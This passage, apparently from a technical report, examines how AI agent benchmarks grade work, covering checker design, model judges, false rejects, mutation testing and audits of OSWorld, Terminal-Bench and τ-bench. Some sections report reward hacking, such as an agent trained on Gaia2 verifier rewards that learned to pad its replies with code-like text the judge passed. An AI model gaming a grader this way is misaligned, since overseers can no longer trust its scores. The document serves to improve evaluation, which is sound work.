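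On 450 hand-labelled attempts, this combination agreed with the labels 98% of the time, with 99% precision and 95% recall. When the same language model instead received all the actions and criteria at once and gave one overall verdict, agreement was 72%, precision 53% and recall 83%. The improvement must therefore have come from how the work was divided.

The labels recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to give, which may differ from what a user would want. The verifier accepts only one way of making each change. If the annotator used the Chats app and the agent sends the message through Messages, the verifier fails the attempt, even if the recipient reads the same words. The 98% figure shows that the verifier applies its specification correctly, but the specification can still be too narrow.

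### Comparing the costs

OSWorld's checkers took about 738 hours to write, or two hours for each of 369 tasks, but they can now grade any number of attempts using little more than computing time.

Expert marking must be repeated for every attempt. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts in each occupation compare unlabelled work by models and by another professional, including legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model required nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. At an hour each, that is 1,980 hours, more than two and a half times OSWorld's total, and the seven models in the study would need 13,860 hours. The true total may be lower if experts saved time by ranking several models' work together.

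If a checker takes b hours to write and a person takes m hours to mark an attempt, the checker saves time after b/m attempts at the task. A checker that takes two hours to write breaks even after two attempts if marking takes an hour, and after 12 if marking takes ten minutes, which is more realistic for a short desktop task. A benchmark that runs each agent three times on the task reaches 12 attempts with its fourth agent. Time spent maintaining the checker raises the break-even point.

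But two hours wouldn't be enough to write a good checker for most GDPval tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. *Mind2Web 2* is a better guide to how long it takes to set up grading for complex answers. Its 130 tasks took at least 1,000 hours of work, or nearly eight hours each, although that includes devising the tasks. A language model wrote the first draft of each grading program, but people still had to check and correct it.

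The work of building a judge is spread over all the tasks it serves. An expert spent three weeks on the Universal Verifier, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. An AI agent that started without those prompts reached about 70% of the expert's quality in roughly a day, and one that started from the expert's version improved on it. People also had to label 246 attempts to test the judge. Unlike ordinary code, the judge costs money for every verdict.

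Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model judge to stand in for their experts. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap looks small partly because a tie counts as half agreement with a win or a loss, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The judge, based on GPT-5, was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. The team still recommends human experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later used judges with rubrics on GDPval tasks and found that three models agreed with each other in 72% to 77% of cases. This measures consistency, and the judges could still be making the same mistakes.

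### Repeatability, ageing and gaming

Cost is only one of the differences between the methods.

| | Shared rule | Tailored checker | Model judge with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per task | A reference answer | Design, code and tests | A rubric and comparison with human marks |
| Valid outcomes accepted | Those that match a stored form | Those the author allowed for | Potentially many that nobody foresaw |
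| Repeatability | Same verdict every time | Same verdict on the same final state | Can vary between runs and judge models |
| Comparability between tasks | Same test everywhere | Strictness depends on the author | Same judge, but rubrics differ |
| Ageing | References go out of date | Software and file formats also change | The judge model may also change |
| Gaming | Guesses and lists of answers | Outcomes that satisfy only the tests | Misleading or confusing text |

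*DataClawEval* (2026), a set of 100 data-engineering tasks, makes the case for grading with repeatable code. Its scripts run the agent's work against a live database, check the results row by row, and give the same score each time. Two model judges received the same scoring criteria but saw only text, so they couldn't observe errors that appear when the code runs. The study concludes that the scripts are irreplaceable. However, it treated the scripts' scores as the truth, so it counted every disagreement as a judge's error and couldn't have found a mistake in a script.

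Fixing the judge's settings and model version makes its verdicts more repeatable, but companies eventually withdraw old models. Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. On their 140 test attempts, the share of failures the judge accepted fell from 45% to 10%, while the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, even if the tasks and instructions are identical. The choice of judge can affect a score as much as the choice of agent. One GPT-5 agent's success rate on WebVoyager was 90.6% with the original judge and 71.0% with the Universal Verifier.

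Froger and colleagues trained an agent using rewards from an early version of the Gaia2 verifier, and the agent learned to game the verifier's judge. On search tasks, where the final message was the only change to grade, the agent began to fill its messages with long strings of code-like text. The judge passed these messages even though they contained no useful answer. Adding a check of the message's style stopped the exploit in later training runs. If the expected answer were a city's name, an exact comparison would have rejected those messages, but also many correct sentences containing the name.

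### One shared bug or many separate ones

A shared grader's errors can also affect many tasks at once, unlike those of a checker tailored to one task. Suppose 120 of a benchmark's 400 tasks use the same function to compare dates. If the function misreads dates that start with the day, it can reject correct answers on all 120. An agent that writes "3 May" might lose dozens of passes that an equally capable agent writing "May 3" would keep. Adding more tasks that use this function won't reduce the bias.

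The fault is fairly easy to find, though. If the agent regularly writes dates in the affected format, a reviewer who reads 20 randomly chosen tasks will almost certainly see it, since the chance that none of them uses the function is about 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Correcting the function fixes all 120 tasks at once, and the benchmark's maintainers can regrade old attempts if they kept the outcomes. SWE-bench's program for reading test logs had this type of fault.

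Now suppose the benchmark has 400 separate checkers, and 20 of them have unrelated bugs. One checker ignores a subdomain, another requires a total in column C, and a third accepts an empty file. Each bug affects only one task, or a quarter of a percentage point of the score. But a reviewer who reads 20 random checkers will find one bug on average and miss the other 19. To find them all, someone has to examine all 400 checkers, and each correction fixes only one task. The repair of SWE-Bench Pro, which changed 391 tasks, shows how much work this can take.

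Scattered bugs partly cancel out in the average if they are equally likely to help or hurt an agent. In practice, false rejects may be more common, because authors tend to build checkers around the solution they have in mind. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a human review of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The reviewers examined every attempt that the scripts had passed and found no false accepts. Among the failures of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one person found 37 false rejects and another found 35, with 34 in common. These bugs were in separate scripts, but they all lowered the score. In one case, the agent had added a column at position D and the script checked only column C.

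A model judge is like a shared function in that one flaw, such as a tendency to accept the agent's account, can affect every task. It is harder to fix than a date function because a new line in its prompt may correct one mistake but also change verdicts on unrelated tasks. The team then has to compare the judge with human marks again.

Most benchmarks mix these patterns. Some of OSWorld's functions serve a single task and others serve many, so a bug may affect one task or dozens. Reviewers can start with the functions that serve the most tasks, then check those that serve only one.

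### Starting from the outcome

The author of a task can choose a grader by first asking what the user should have when the agent finishes.

1. If it is a short answer with one standard form, store the answer and use a shared comparison that suits its type.
2. If it is a changed file, setting or record, inspect the final state. Use existing functions where they test everything the instruction requires, and write new code where they don't.
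3. If it is working code, run it. Test the behaviour that the instruction asks for, without relying on names or messages it leaves open.
4. If it is prose, a design or advice, write a rubric and use a judge whose verdicts on a sample of attempts match those of qualified people. If no judge does so well enough, have people mark the work.
5. If it has several of these parts, grade each part with the method that suits it, and decide in advance whether an attempt must pass all of them.

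The new sheet in the expense workbook task belongs under the second step. If the instruction also asked for a note explaining why travel costs had risen, code could check that the figures in the note match the workbook, and a model judge could assess whether the explanation follows from those figures.

Anthropic recommends deterministic graders (code that gives the same verdict every time) where possible, model judges where necessary or for extra flexibility, and people for occasional validation. When a customer wants a refund, for example, code can confirm that the refund is in the database and the ticket is closed, while a model judge assesses whether the agent explained the decision clearly.

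"Where possible" needs a careful reading, because almost anything can be tested deterministically in some way. A program can check an essay for keywords, but it may fail a good essay that lacks them or pass a bad one that has them all. Code should be the first choice where it can test what the instruction asks for, not just something easy to count.

Rubrics make the most sense when people can recognise good work but can't specify all its forms in advance. Anthropic suggests grading each aspect with a separate judge, so that good style is less likely to hide a factual error. It also suggests letting judges answer "Unknown" when they lack evidence. The benchmark then needs a rule for handling "Unknown" answers. Having a person review them takes time, and counting them all as failures would wrongly reject some good work.

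Human marking is worth paying for when there are few attempts and a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, or when quality depends on professional judgement. GDPval's experts considered structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, and they could flag problems that no rubric mentioned. They still disagreed often, so one expert's verdict on one attempt would be weak evidence, and the study collected several comparisons for each task.

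### Rewriting the task to have a short answer

An author can also avoid a difficult grading problem by changing the question. OpenAI's BrowseComp consists of 1,266 web-search questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. An agent may have to go through hundreds of pages, but its final answer is usually a single, unambiguous string that can be graded with a simple comparison.

This works only if the question has one answer. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark of the same kind, requires each answer to be unique, stable over time and supported by public web pages. When a model gives a different answer during development, a person checks whether it is also plausible. An author who stops searching after finding one match may wrongly think the answer is unique.

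The same method could turn "Write a report on our suppliers' prices" into "Which supplier raised its prices most between January and June?" The new question still requires the agent to find and compare the prices, and anyone can check the answer. But it no longer tests whether the agent can decide which changes matter or explain them to a manager. An agent can also pass by reaching the right name through a lucky guess or faulty reasoning.

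*Mind2Web 2* criticises BrowseComp on these grounds, arguing that questions with fixed, short answers differ systematically from what people ask search agents to do. Its results show that this difference can affect scores. Most of the systems it tested did worse on the 57 tasks whose answers change over time, such as current prices or hotel availability, than on the rest. It also found faults that a grader would miss if it read only a short final answer. Some agents cited invented links, and one visited the correct page but gave the wrong address for it.

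## Testing a checker against correct solutions

To look for false rejects, a checker's author runs it on correct solutions and investigates any that it rejects. The author's own solution is easy to test but seldom reveals much, so most of the work is obtaining correct solutions that the author would not have written.

### The procedure in order

1. Run the reference solution from the task's starting state and require a pass. If a benchmark generates many versions of a task, do this for every version that agents will receive. *EnvOS* follows this rule, and a check that couldn't run doesn't count as passed.
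2. Ask at least two people who did not write the task to solve it from the instruction alone, without seeing the checker or the reference solution.
3. Collect more correct solutions that differ in route, format and end state. Some can come from agents. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, recommends turning the log of an agent's attempt into a script that a reviewer can step through.
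4. Run the checker on all of them, starting each from a clean copy of the environment.
5. For each rejection, decide whether the checker, the instruction or the solution is at fault. Repair the fault, then run the whole collection again.

Someone has to judge whether each solution is correct without relying on the checker. If the author keeps only the solutions that pass, the test can't reveal cases where the checker rejects a correct solution.

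The expense workbook task illustrates the last step. The instruction was to put the total of column C in a new sheet, and the checker looked in that sheet for a cell with the value 1284.50. The table lists five solutions that people or agents might submit.

| Solution | Verdict | At fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula typed into the new sheet | Pass | – | – |
| A formula written by a script, which no spreadsheet program has calculated yet | Fail | Checker | Recalculate the workbook before reading it |
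| A script's total of 1284.4999999999998 | Fail | Checker | Allow a difference of less than half a cent |
| A cell with the text "Total: $1,284.50" | Fail | Instruction | Ask for a number, or accept text as well |
| A total that leaves out the last row | Fail | Solution | Keep it as an example of wrong work |

In the fourth case, reasonable people could disagree about whether the text is good enough, so the author should settle the question in the instruction. New people must then attempt the task, because the earlier solvers worked from different wording. Dan and colleagues did this with their repairs to SWE-Bench Pro.

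### Why one reference solution proves little

If the reference solution passes, that rules out basic faults, such as a missing file or a checker that crashes every time. But the same person usually writes both the reference solution and the checker. If that person assumes the results belong in a file called `results.csv`, both programs will use that name, and the reference solution will pass even if the instruction never mentions the name.

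*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes many benchmark faults to task authors who become attached to their own solution and assume that the choices they made are obvious to everyone.

As a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, Bercovich also saw some reference solutions that went straight to the answer because their authors already knew what was wrong with the system. He prefers a solution that first runs the commands a newcomer would need to find the problem. If its author can't find such commands, the task probably depends on information the agent doesn't have.

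One of Bercovich's own tasks shows how a checker can depend on the author's method. The agent had to install Windows XP in a virtual machine, with an administrator account named "tb-admin". To confirm that the account existed, the checker searched the virtual disk for an account picture that would be there only if certain setup scripts had run. Bercovich's solution used those scripts. An agent that created the account in some other way might meet the instruction and still fail. (The task never entered the official benchmark, because it took too long to run.)

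Even the reference solution may need to be run more than once. For another task, Bercovich trained word2vec, a model that represents words as lists of numbers, and tested it with the analogy "queen − woman + man = king". Over 25 runs, the rank of "king" among the model's answers varied from 1 to 40. A checker that required "king" to be in the top 20 would have failed some of these correct runs. Repeated runs measure how much one solution's results vary, but they don't test whether the checker accepts other methods.

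### How many correct solutions are enough

Suppose that a checker rejects a share r of all correct solutions to a task. If an author tests it on n independent correct solutions, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Correct solutions, all passed | 95% upper bound on the false-reject rate |
|---|---|
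| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a checker accepts all ten correct solutions in a test, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it rejects correct work is about 26%. The true rate may be zero, but if it were above 26%, a test with ten solutions would produce at least one rejection more than 95% of the time. For larger numbers of solutions, the bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of solutions.

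The bound applies only to solutions that had no influence on the checker. Suppose one of ten correct solutions fails, and the author corrects the checker so that all ten pass. That result doesn't justify the 26% figure, but ten new correct solutions would if they all passed. If the author instead leaves the checker as it is, one rejection in ten gives an upper bound of 39%.

Collecting thirty correct solutions for every task would take a lot of work, since a benchmark the size of OSWorld, with 369 tasks, would need 11,070. The author can get a useful bound on the average false-reject rate with far fewer. Two correct solutions per task make 738, and if they all passed, the average rate across the tasks would be at most 0.4% with the same confidence. Individual checkers could still be bad, because a checker that rejects half of all correct solutions has a one in four chance of accepting both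 of the solutions it is tested on.

### What counts as independent

The formula treats each solution as a random draw from the correct solutions that agents would produce. For this to be roughly true, the solvers must work separately and know only what the agent will know. A solver who has seen the reference solution may copy its file names without noticing that the instruction doesn't specify them. Ten copies of one workbook with different sheet names are also not ten independent solutions, because they share almost every choice that could trigger a false reject.

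Human solvers may also work differently from agents. Ten office workers might all type the formula into a spreadsheet program, which calculates it, so none of them would produce the uncalculated formula that a script can leave behind. Ten attempts by one model fairly represent how that model works, but another model may work differently.

Even a good sample can easily miss rare methods. If one correct solution in 20 uses a particular method, there is a 60% chance that none of ten random solutions will use it. An author can find faults more efficiently by deliberately looking for unusual methods. The formula then doesn't strictly apply, because the collection is no longer a random sample. But if the checker is more likely to reject unusual solutions than ordinary ones, a collection with no rejections is better evidence than the formula suggests.

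METR, the research organisation whose study of software maintainers appeared earlier, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks independently so that it can measure how long the tasks take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. An attempt that fails despite sound work can therefore reveal a fault in the task.

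Such attempts are scarce for long tasks, which have the most requirements to get wrong. After a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that it expected to take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured human completion times for only five of them.

### How OSWorld and Terminal-Bench test their tasks

Xie and colleagues had two authors review each proposed OSWorld task for feasibility and ambiguity before a third, the annotator, prepared it. The annotator then tried the checker on test cases they had designed. Once the task was ready, two authors who had not annotated it attempted it as if they were agents. These attempts revealed unclear instructions, crashes, and serious cases of checkers passing wrong solutions or failing correct ones, which the authors and annotators fixed together.

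The team kept testing while it measured how well people and agents did on the benchmark. Different people reviewed each task three times to see whether its checker matched the instruction and graded different solutions correctly. The team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks, or a little more than an hour per task.

Two independent attempts are a good way to find gross faults, but they have only a 19% chance of exposing a checker that rejects one correct solution in ten. Many such faults evidently survived, since people later found false rejects in OSWorld-Verified. Xie and colleagues had acknowledged that more time and more deliberate attempts to break the checkers would reduce both kinds of error.

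The students who later attempted OSWorld's tasks for the first time passed 72.36%, compared with 88% on a sample of 100 WebArena tasks. Xie and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that OSWorld is harder, which is probably right. But the 27.64% that failed would include any correct attempts the checkers rejected, so reviewing each failure could reveal a faulty checker.

Tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0 go through human review and automated trials. Outside contributors write the tasks, and reviewers assess the proposal and the finished work. Experts in the task's field look for mismatches between the instruction and the checker. The maintainers also run the reference solution, several strong agents, and an agent that tries to cheat. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, reruns the reference solution after every change to a task and requires it to get a full score. It also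 has an automated reviewer apply 35 criteria, including whether a reader could work out the tests from the instruction alone.

OSWorld got most of its alternative solutions from people, while Terminal-Bench relies much more on agents. Agents cost less and tend to use the same methods as the agents the benchmark will later measure, but they can't provide correct solutions to tasks they can't do. The best models passed only about 34% of attempts in the first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0, so for some tasks the reference solution may have been the only correct one available.

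*TerminalWorld* (2026), another command-line benchmark, used a lighter procedure for its verified tasks. Four authors ran each reference solution step by step, repaired the environment where necessary, and confirmed that the instruction stated everything the tests required. This can catch an unstated file name if the reviewer reads carefully. But a reviewer who follows the reference solution is less likely to think of a different one than someone who has to solve the task without it.

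Terminal-Bench's history suggests that no single round of checks is enough. Merrill and Shaw (2025) released version 2.0 after users found faulty tasks in the original, and they describe substantial checking by people and language models. Six months later, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine depended on outside software or websites that had changed, and eight gave too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach, sometimes the reference solution itself, to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. Version 3.0 went through the more elaborate review, but the next update still fixed 19 tasks for unreliable results or faulty specifications.

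### Requirements that only the checker contains

According to Anthropic, an audit of Terminal-Bench revealed that a task may require the agent to write a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests check only one location. An agent that saves a correct script elsewhere fails.

An independent solver will expose this fault only if it puts the script somewhere other than where the checker looks. The checker has to find the script somehow, so the instruction is at fault and should state the path.

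The instruction for another Terminal-Bench task, `query-optimize`, specified the PostgreSQL database system, but the tests required output for Spark SQL, which uses a different SQL dialect. Anyone who followed the instruction would fail. The maintainers rewrote the task to use PostgreSQL throughout.

Anthropic reports that several of METR's tasks asked agents to optimise something until it reached a stated score, but the grader passed only scores above that threshold. For example, if the instruction is to reach 90% accuracy and the checker requires `accuracy > 0.90`, an agent that follows the instruction and stops at exactly 90% fails, while one that ignores the target and continues to 93% passes. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions and gave better scores to models that didn't.

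A reference solution can easily miss this fault, because its author may go well past the threshold to show that the task is possible. The correct solutions should therefore include one that just meets each limit in the instruction. If a purchase may cost up to $500, for example, one solution should make a purchase of exactly $500. In the accuracy example, the instruction is clear, so the checker should change to `accuracy >= 0.90`.

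In its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 tasks from a collection of 170 and changed the definitions of 40 others. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, tasks that agents could easily game, and errors in the scoring code.

### When the reference solution is wrong

If a checker uses the reference solution's output as its standard, running that solution through the checker can't reveal that the solution is wrong. The checkers in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from several sciences, compare the agent's results with those of a reference program, so the reference program always passes.

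Tu and colleagues reported 12 faults in this benchmark, and its creators confirmed all of them. Four were errors in the reference solutions. One solution used the wrong measure of fit because of a mix-up between the correlation coefficient r and R², and another calculated the wrong deforestation rate. An agent that did the analysis correctly would get a different number and could fail.

In BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, experts revised 17 of 50 sampled tasks. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues and classified three as errors in the reference solution. In one, the author had counted a gene as protein-coding when it isn't. The other 21 were gaps in the instruction.

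These counts depend on whether an issue is attributed to the instruction or to the reference solution. In one BIXBench task, the reference program adjusted for patients' sex, but the instruction didn't mention this adjustment. The instruction could be missing a requirement, or the program could include an unrequested step. Tu and colleagues classify an issue as a fault in the instruction whenever both descriptions fit, so another reader might count more wrong reference solutions.

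Benchmarks that ask for database queries have similar problems, as the recheck of BIRD's reference queries showed. Tu and colleagues also cite *ELT-Bench-Verified*, a revision of a data-engineering benchmark. It used a language model to trace the causes of failures and people to confirm them. According to its subtitle, faults in the original benchmark had led researchers to underestimate agents.

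Independent attempts are the best protection against a wrong reference. If two people work separately and both get 0.71 where the reference is 0.84, the author should recheck the reference before assuming they are wrong. They may still have made the same mistake, but two people seldom reach the same wrong number by accident, so a shared mistake usually suggests that the instruction is ambiguous.

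### Why a task that no agent passes is suspect

Anthropic advises that if a strong model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. As agents improve, a task that they always fail is more likely to be broken. Suppose a benchmark has five broken tasks and 20 sound tasks that are too hard for a weak agent. Five of the 25 tasks that the weak agent always fails are broken. A stronger agent can do 18 of the 20 hard tasks, so it always fails only seven tasks, of which five are broken.

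The number of attempts also matters. An agent that can do a task 5% of the time has a 77% chance of failing five attempts in a row, so five failures are weak evidence that an agent can't do the task. The chance that it fails 100 in a row is only 0.6%.

Terminal-Bench's revision supports Anthropic's advice. Agents had never passed several of the tasks in version 2.0, but after the repairs, every task in version 2.1 had been passed by at least one agent. OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 kept failing also found faults in more than half of them. On a new and deliberately difficult benchmark, more of the unsolved tasks will be sound. The advice is a reason to investigate unsolved tasks. Deleting them without investigation could remove the problems that separate the best agents from the rest.

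Bercovich runs an agent five times and looks for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening the text editor nano and getting stuck because it couldn't operate it, so the agent was clearly at fault. If the agent works sensibly in all five runs but fails the same test each time, the checker or the instruction is a more likely cause. A person can then try the task, or check by hand whether one of the rejected outcomes meets the instruction.

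A single pass doesn't prove that a task's checker is fair. As SWE-bench showed, an agent can pass an unfair test because it remembers or has copied the original solution.

### Automated audits before release

Many of these faults are visible in the task's files, so a language model can look for them before anyone attempts the task. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard to do this. It gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the checker and a description of the environment in a single prompt. The model works out what the instruction requires, traces the reference solution and the checker line by line, and looks for missing requirements or software. It then merges findings that a single repair would resolve. Each finding cites the relevant lines and suggests a repair, and a person decides whether the fault is real.

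In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instruction named the data file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. In another, the agent had to list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the checker searched for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Both tasks had been through several rounds of human review. BenchGuard identified seven to ten of the 12 confirmed faults when it used a single model, and 11 when it combined five models. But the list of 12 came from BenchGuard's own audit, so these figures don't show how many faults it missed.

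BIXBench provides a fairer test, because the experts had revised its tasks independently. The five models together identified 20 of the 24 issues exactly and three more in part, while the best single model identified 13 exactly. A language model judged which findings matched which issues. When Tu and colleagues used two other judges, the count of exact matches fell to 19 and 17. The audit of 50 tasks took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38, about 29 cents per task.

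The audit's precision, the share of its findings that are real faults, is harder to establish. On the 17 tasks that the experts had revised, about 68% of the findings matched a known issue at least partly. Across all 50 tasks, the models produced 383 findings, of which 111 (29%) matched. The second figure is more relevant to a new benchmark, where the auditor doesn't know which tasks are faulty. Tu and colleagues warn that such figures aren't true precision, because the experts may have missed some faults.

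The team sorted the other 272 findings by hand in under an hour. It judged 24 to be strong signs of a real contradiction, but these concerned only five tasks because several models had reported the same problems. In one task, the checker's clean-up step removed a minus sign. In another, the reference solution silently dropped two samples from the data. All five models reported this, but the experts' revision had not fixed it. Most of the remaining findings were general complaints about the checker, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent would have had anyway.

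None of the models noticed that "frequency ratio" was ambiguous in one BIXBench question. They only partly identified three other issues, which involved conventions in the field. A model that compares files is good at spotting inconsistencies between them, but it may not know that biologists would read a phrase in two ways.

Giving the models examples of agents' work helped in some cases. With agents' programs from ScienceAgentBench, the best model found 11 of the 12 faults, up from ten. On BIXBench, where the models received only summaries of the agents' work, one model improved from 11 exact matches to 16, while the previous best model fell from 13 to eight.

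Tu and colleagues have not yet tested BenchGuard on web, desktop or software-repair benchmarks, where much of the relevant behaviour is in the programs the agent uses. In the expense workbook task, for example, the instruction, reference solution and checker are consistent with each other. The false reject occurs only because some scripts save a workbook without calculating its formulas. An auditing model might predict this problem, but running such a script and grading its output would reveal it directly. The automated audit costs 29 cents per task, so it makes sense to run it first, so that the people who attempt the task don't spend their time finding a misnamed file.

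## Testing a checker against wrong and empty solutions

A checker consisting only of the line `return PASS` would accept every correct solution, so a checker's author also has to run it on wrong solutions and confirm that it rejects them.

### The wrong solutions to run

A useful set has at least five kinds of wrong solution.

1. An agent that does nothing. Run it once with an empty reply and once with a reply that claims success.
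2. An agent that returns every possible answer. If it passes, the checker only tests whether the right answer is somewhere in the outcome.
3. Near-misses. Take a correct solution and break one requirement, by skipping a step, changing a value or going just past a stated limit. If a purchase may cost up to $500, try one that costs $500.01.
4. The right result with an unwanted side effect, such as a correct order that the agent submits twice.
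5. A correct solution to a different task. Abrich graded correct runs from AppWorld and WorkArena with the checkers of other tasks in the same benchmark, and none of 2,689 such runs passed.

The first two can usually serve a whole benchmark, while near-misses and side effects depend on the task. A good way to create a near-miss is to break a step that changes something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) found that each additional deviation in such a step cut the odds of success on τ-bench's airline tasks by up to 92%. That is partly because τ-bench grades the database those steps change.

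In the expense workbook task, the agent has to put the total of column C in a new sheet. Suppose the checker recalculates the workbook, confirms that it has one more sheet than before, and looks in the new sheet for a number within half a cent of 1284.50.

| Solution | Correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replies "Done" and leaves the workbook alone | No | Fail |
| Fills the new sheet with every amount from $0.01 to $5,000.00 | No | Pass |
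| Leaves the last row out of the total | No | Fail |
| Totals column D | No | Fail |
| Puts the right total in the old sheet | No | Fail |
| Adds the right total but sorts column C by itself | No | Pass |
| Adds the right total but replaces the old sheet's formulas with their current values | No | Pass |
| Adds the right total in a sheet named "Costs" | Yes | Pass |

Seven of the solutions are wrong, and the checker rejects four of them:

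detection rate = wrong solutions rejected / wrong solutions tested = 4/7 ≈ 57%.

The calculation excludes the last solution because the checker correctly accepts it. The author can prevent the second solution by naming a cell in the instruction, since a cell can hold only one total.

### Mutation testing

The near-misses come from mutation testing, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to measure how good a program's tests are. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as turning a plus sign into a minus, and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. Abrich applied this to checkers by treating a benchmark's correct solution as the program and the checker as the tests.

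Mutants can also help an author decide how much testing is enough. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes Questioner, which grades programming homework by comparing a student's program with a reference solution on random inputs. Questioner mutates the reference solution and adds inputs until it has caught all the mutants. For an exercise about whether three numbers are in increasing order, it needed 21 inputs to catch nine mutants.

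Some mutants, or deliberately altered solutions, are still correct. In WorkArena, Abrich left out or changed required work in 93 runs, and nine passed. All nine were harmless because the form's default value happened to be the right one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, made 133 altered solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0 by cutting reference scripts short or corrupting one output file. The official tests accepted 44, but 34 of those still met every requirement. Counting all 44 as misses would give a detection rate of 67%, whereas the tests missed only 10 of the 99 wrong solutions, a detection rate of 90%.

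The same team tested DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten checkers meant to accept any working implementation. They removed one block of changes at a time from each correct patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. In Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate checker for each task, they confirmed errors in 27 of 82 checkers. One of these checkers compared only five totals from a set of processed transactions, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

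A checker's detection rate depends on which mutants the tester chose. A checker that catches 90% of them may catch a larger or smaller share of agents' mistakes, because agents don't make mistakes in the same proportions as a mutation tool.

The set of test cases can have gaps too. Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps on two benchmarks by deleting one of the checker's tests and running every case again. If no verdict changes, none of the cases depends on that test. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also required its cases to expose three useless checkers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.

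### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues included many of these precautions in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025). They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience building benchmarks. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and how a benchmark reports its results.

The items on outcome validity depend on how the benchmark grades. If the grader compares final states, for example, the correct state should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by a trivial or random change. Under the reporting part, a benchmark should include the scores of trivial agents, which readers can use as a baseline.

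The team applied the checklist to SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. A benchmark got one point for each item it satisfied. The team also ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults it found. As already mentioned, seven benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. The team also found gaps in the reporting of all ten.

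The team chose prominent benchmarks, so these counts don't estimate how common such flaws are elsewhere. They also don't show how large the errors are, since one failed item is enough to count as a flaw. The measured effects ranged from a few percentage points on WebArena, partly because of its substring matching, to a possible 100% score on SWE-Lancer for an agent that did no work.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security weaknesses in web applications. One of its checks counted signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack had worked, which overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

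### The idle agent on τ-bench

When a τ-bench conversation ends, the grader compares the customer-service database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required text. When a customer makes a forbidden request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that never replies passes unless the task also requires some text.

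That is how Zhu and colleagues' idle agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the GPT-4o agent's 35%. On the retail tasks, the idle agent passed only 6%, while the GPT-4o agent passed about 61%. Another trivial agent, which replied with all the data in the database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It did better than the idle agent because the required text for some tasks came straight from the database.

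τ-bench also reports how often an agent passes the same task in every one of several attempts, as a measure of consistency. The idle agent gets 38% however many attempts there are, because it does the same thing each time. A real agent's score falls as the number of attempts rises, so the idle agent's lead would grow on the very measure that is supposed to reward reliability.

The idle agent passed every airline task that required no action and no particular reply, and failed all the others, so the comparison doesn't mean that GPT-4o was worse at customer service than an agent that does nothing. Readers would learn more from separate scores for those two groups of tasks, or at least from seeing the idle agent's score beside the others.

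### What later versions of τ-bench changed

After launching τ-bench, the company Sierra released τ²-bench, which added telephone support tasks and grades them by testing the final state. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes new banking tasks and corrections to the older ones. The corrections, many of which came from an audit by Amazon, fix wrong expected actions, clear up ambiguities and tighten the success criteria.

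*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the scoring rules in two releases of τ²-bench. In the March 2026 release, 112 of the 114 retail tasks are also scored on statements that a model judge assesses, but only 40 of those 112 have any such statements. The airline tasks still use the database comparison and the required text. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that the same release had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When he graded 800 older attempts by the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

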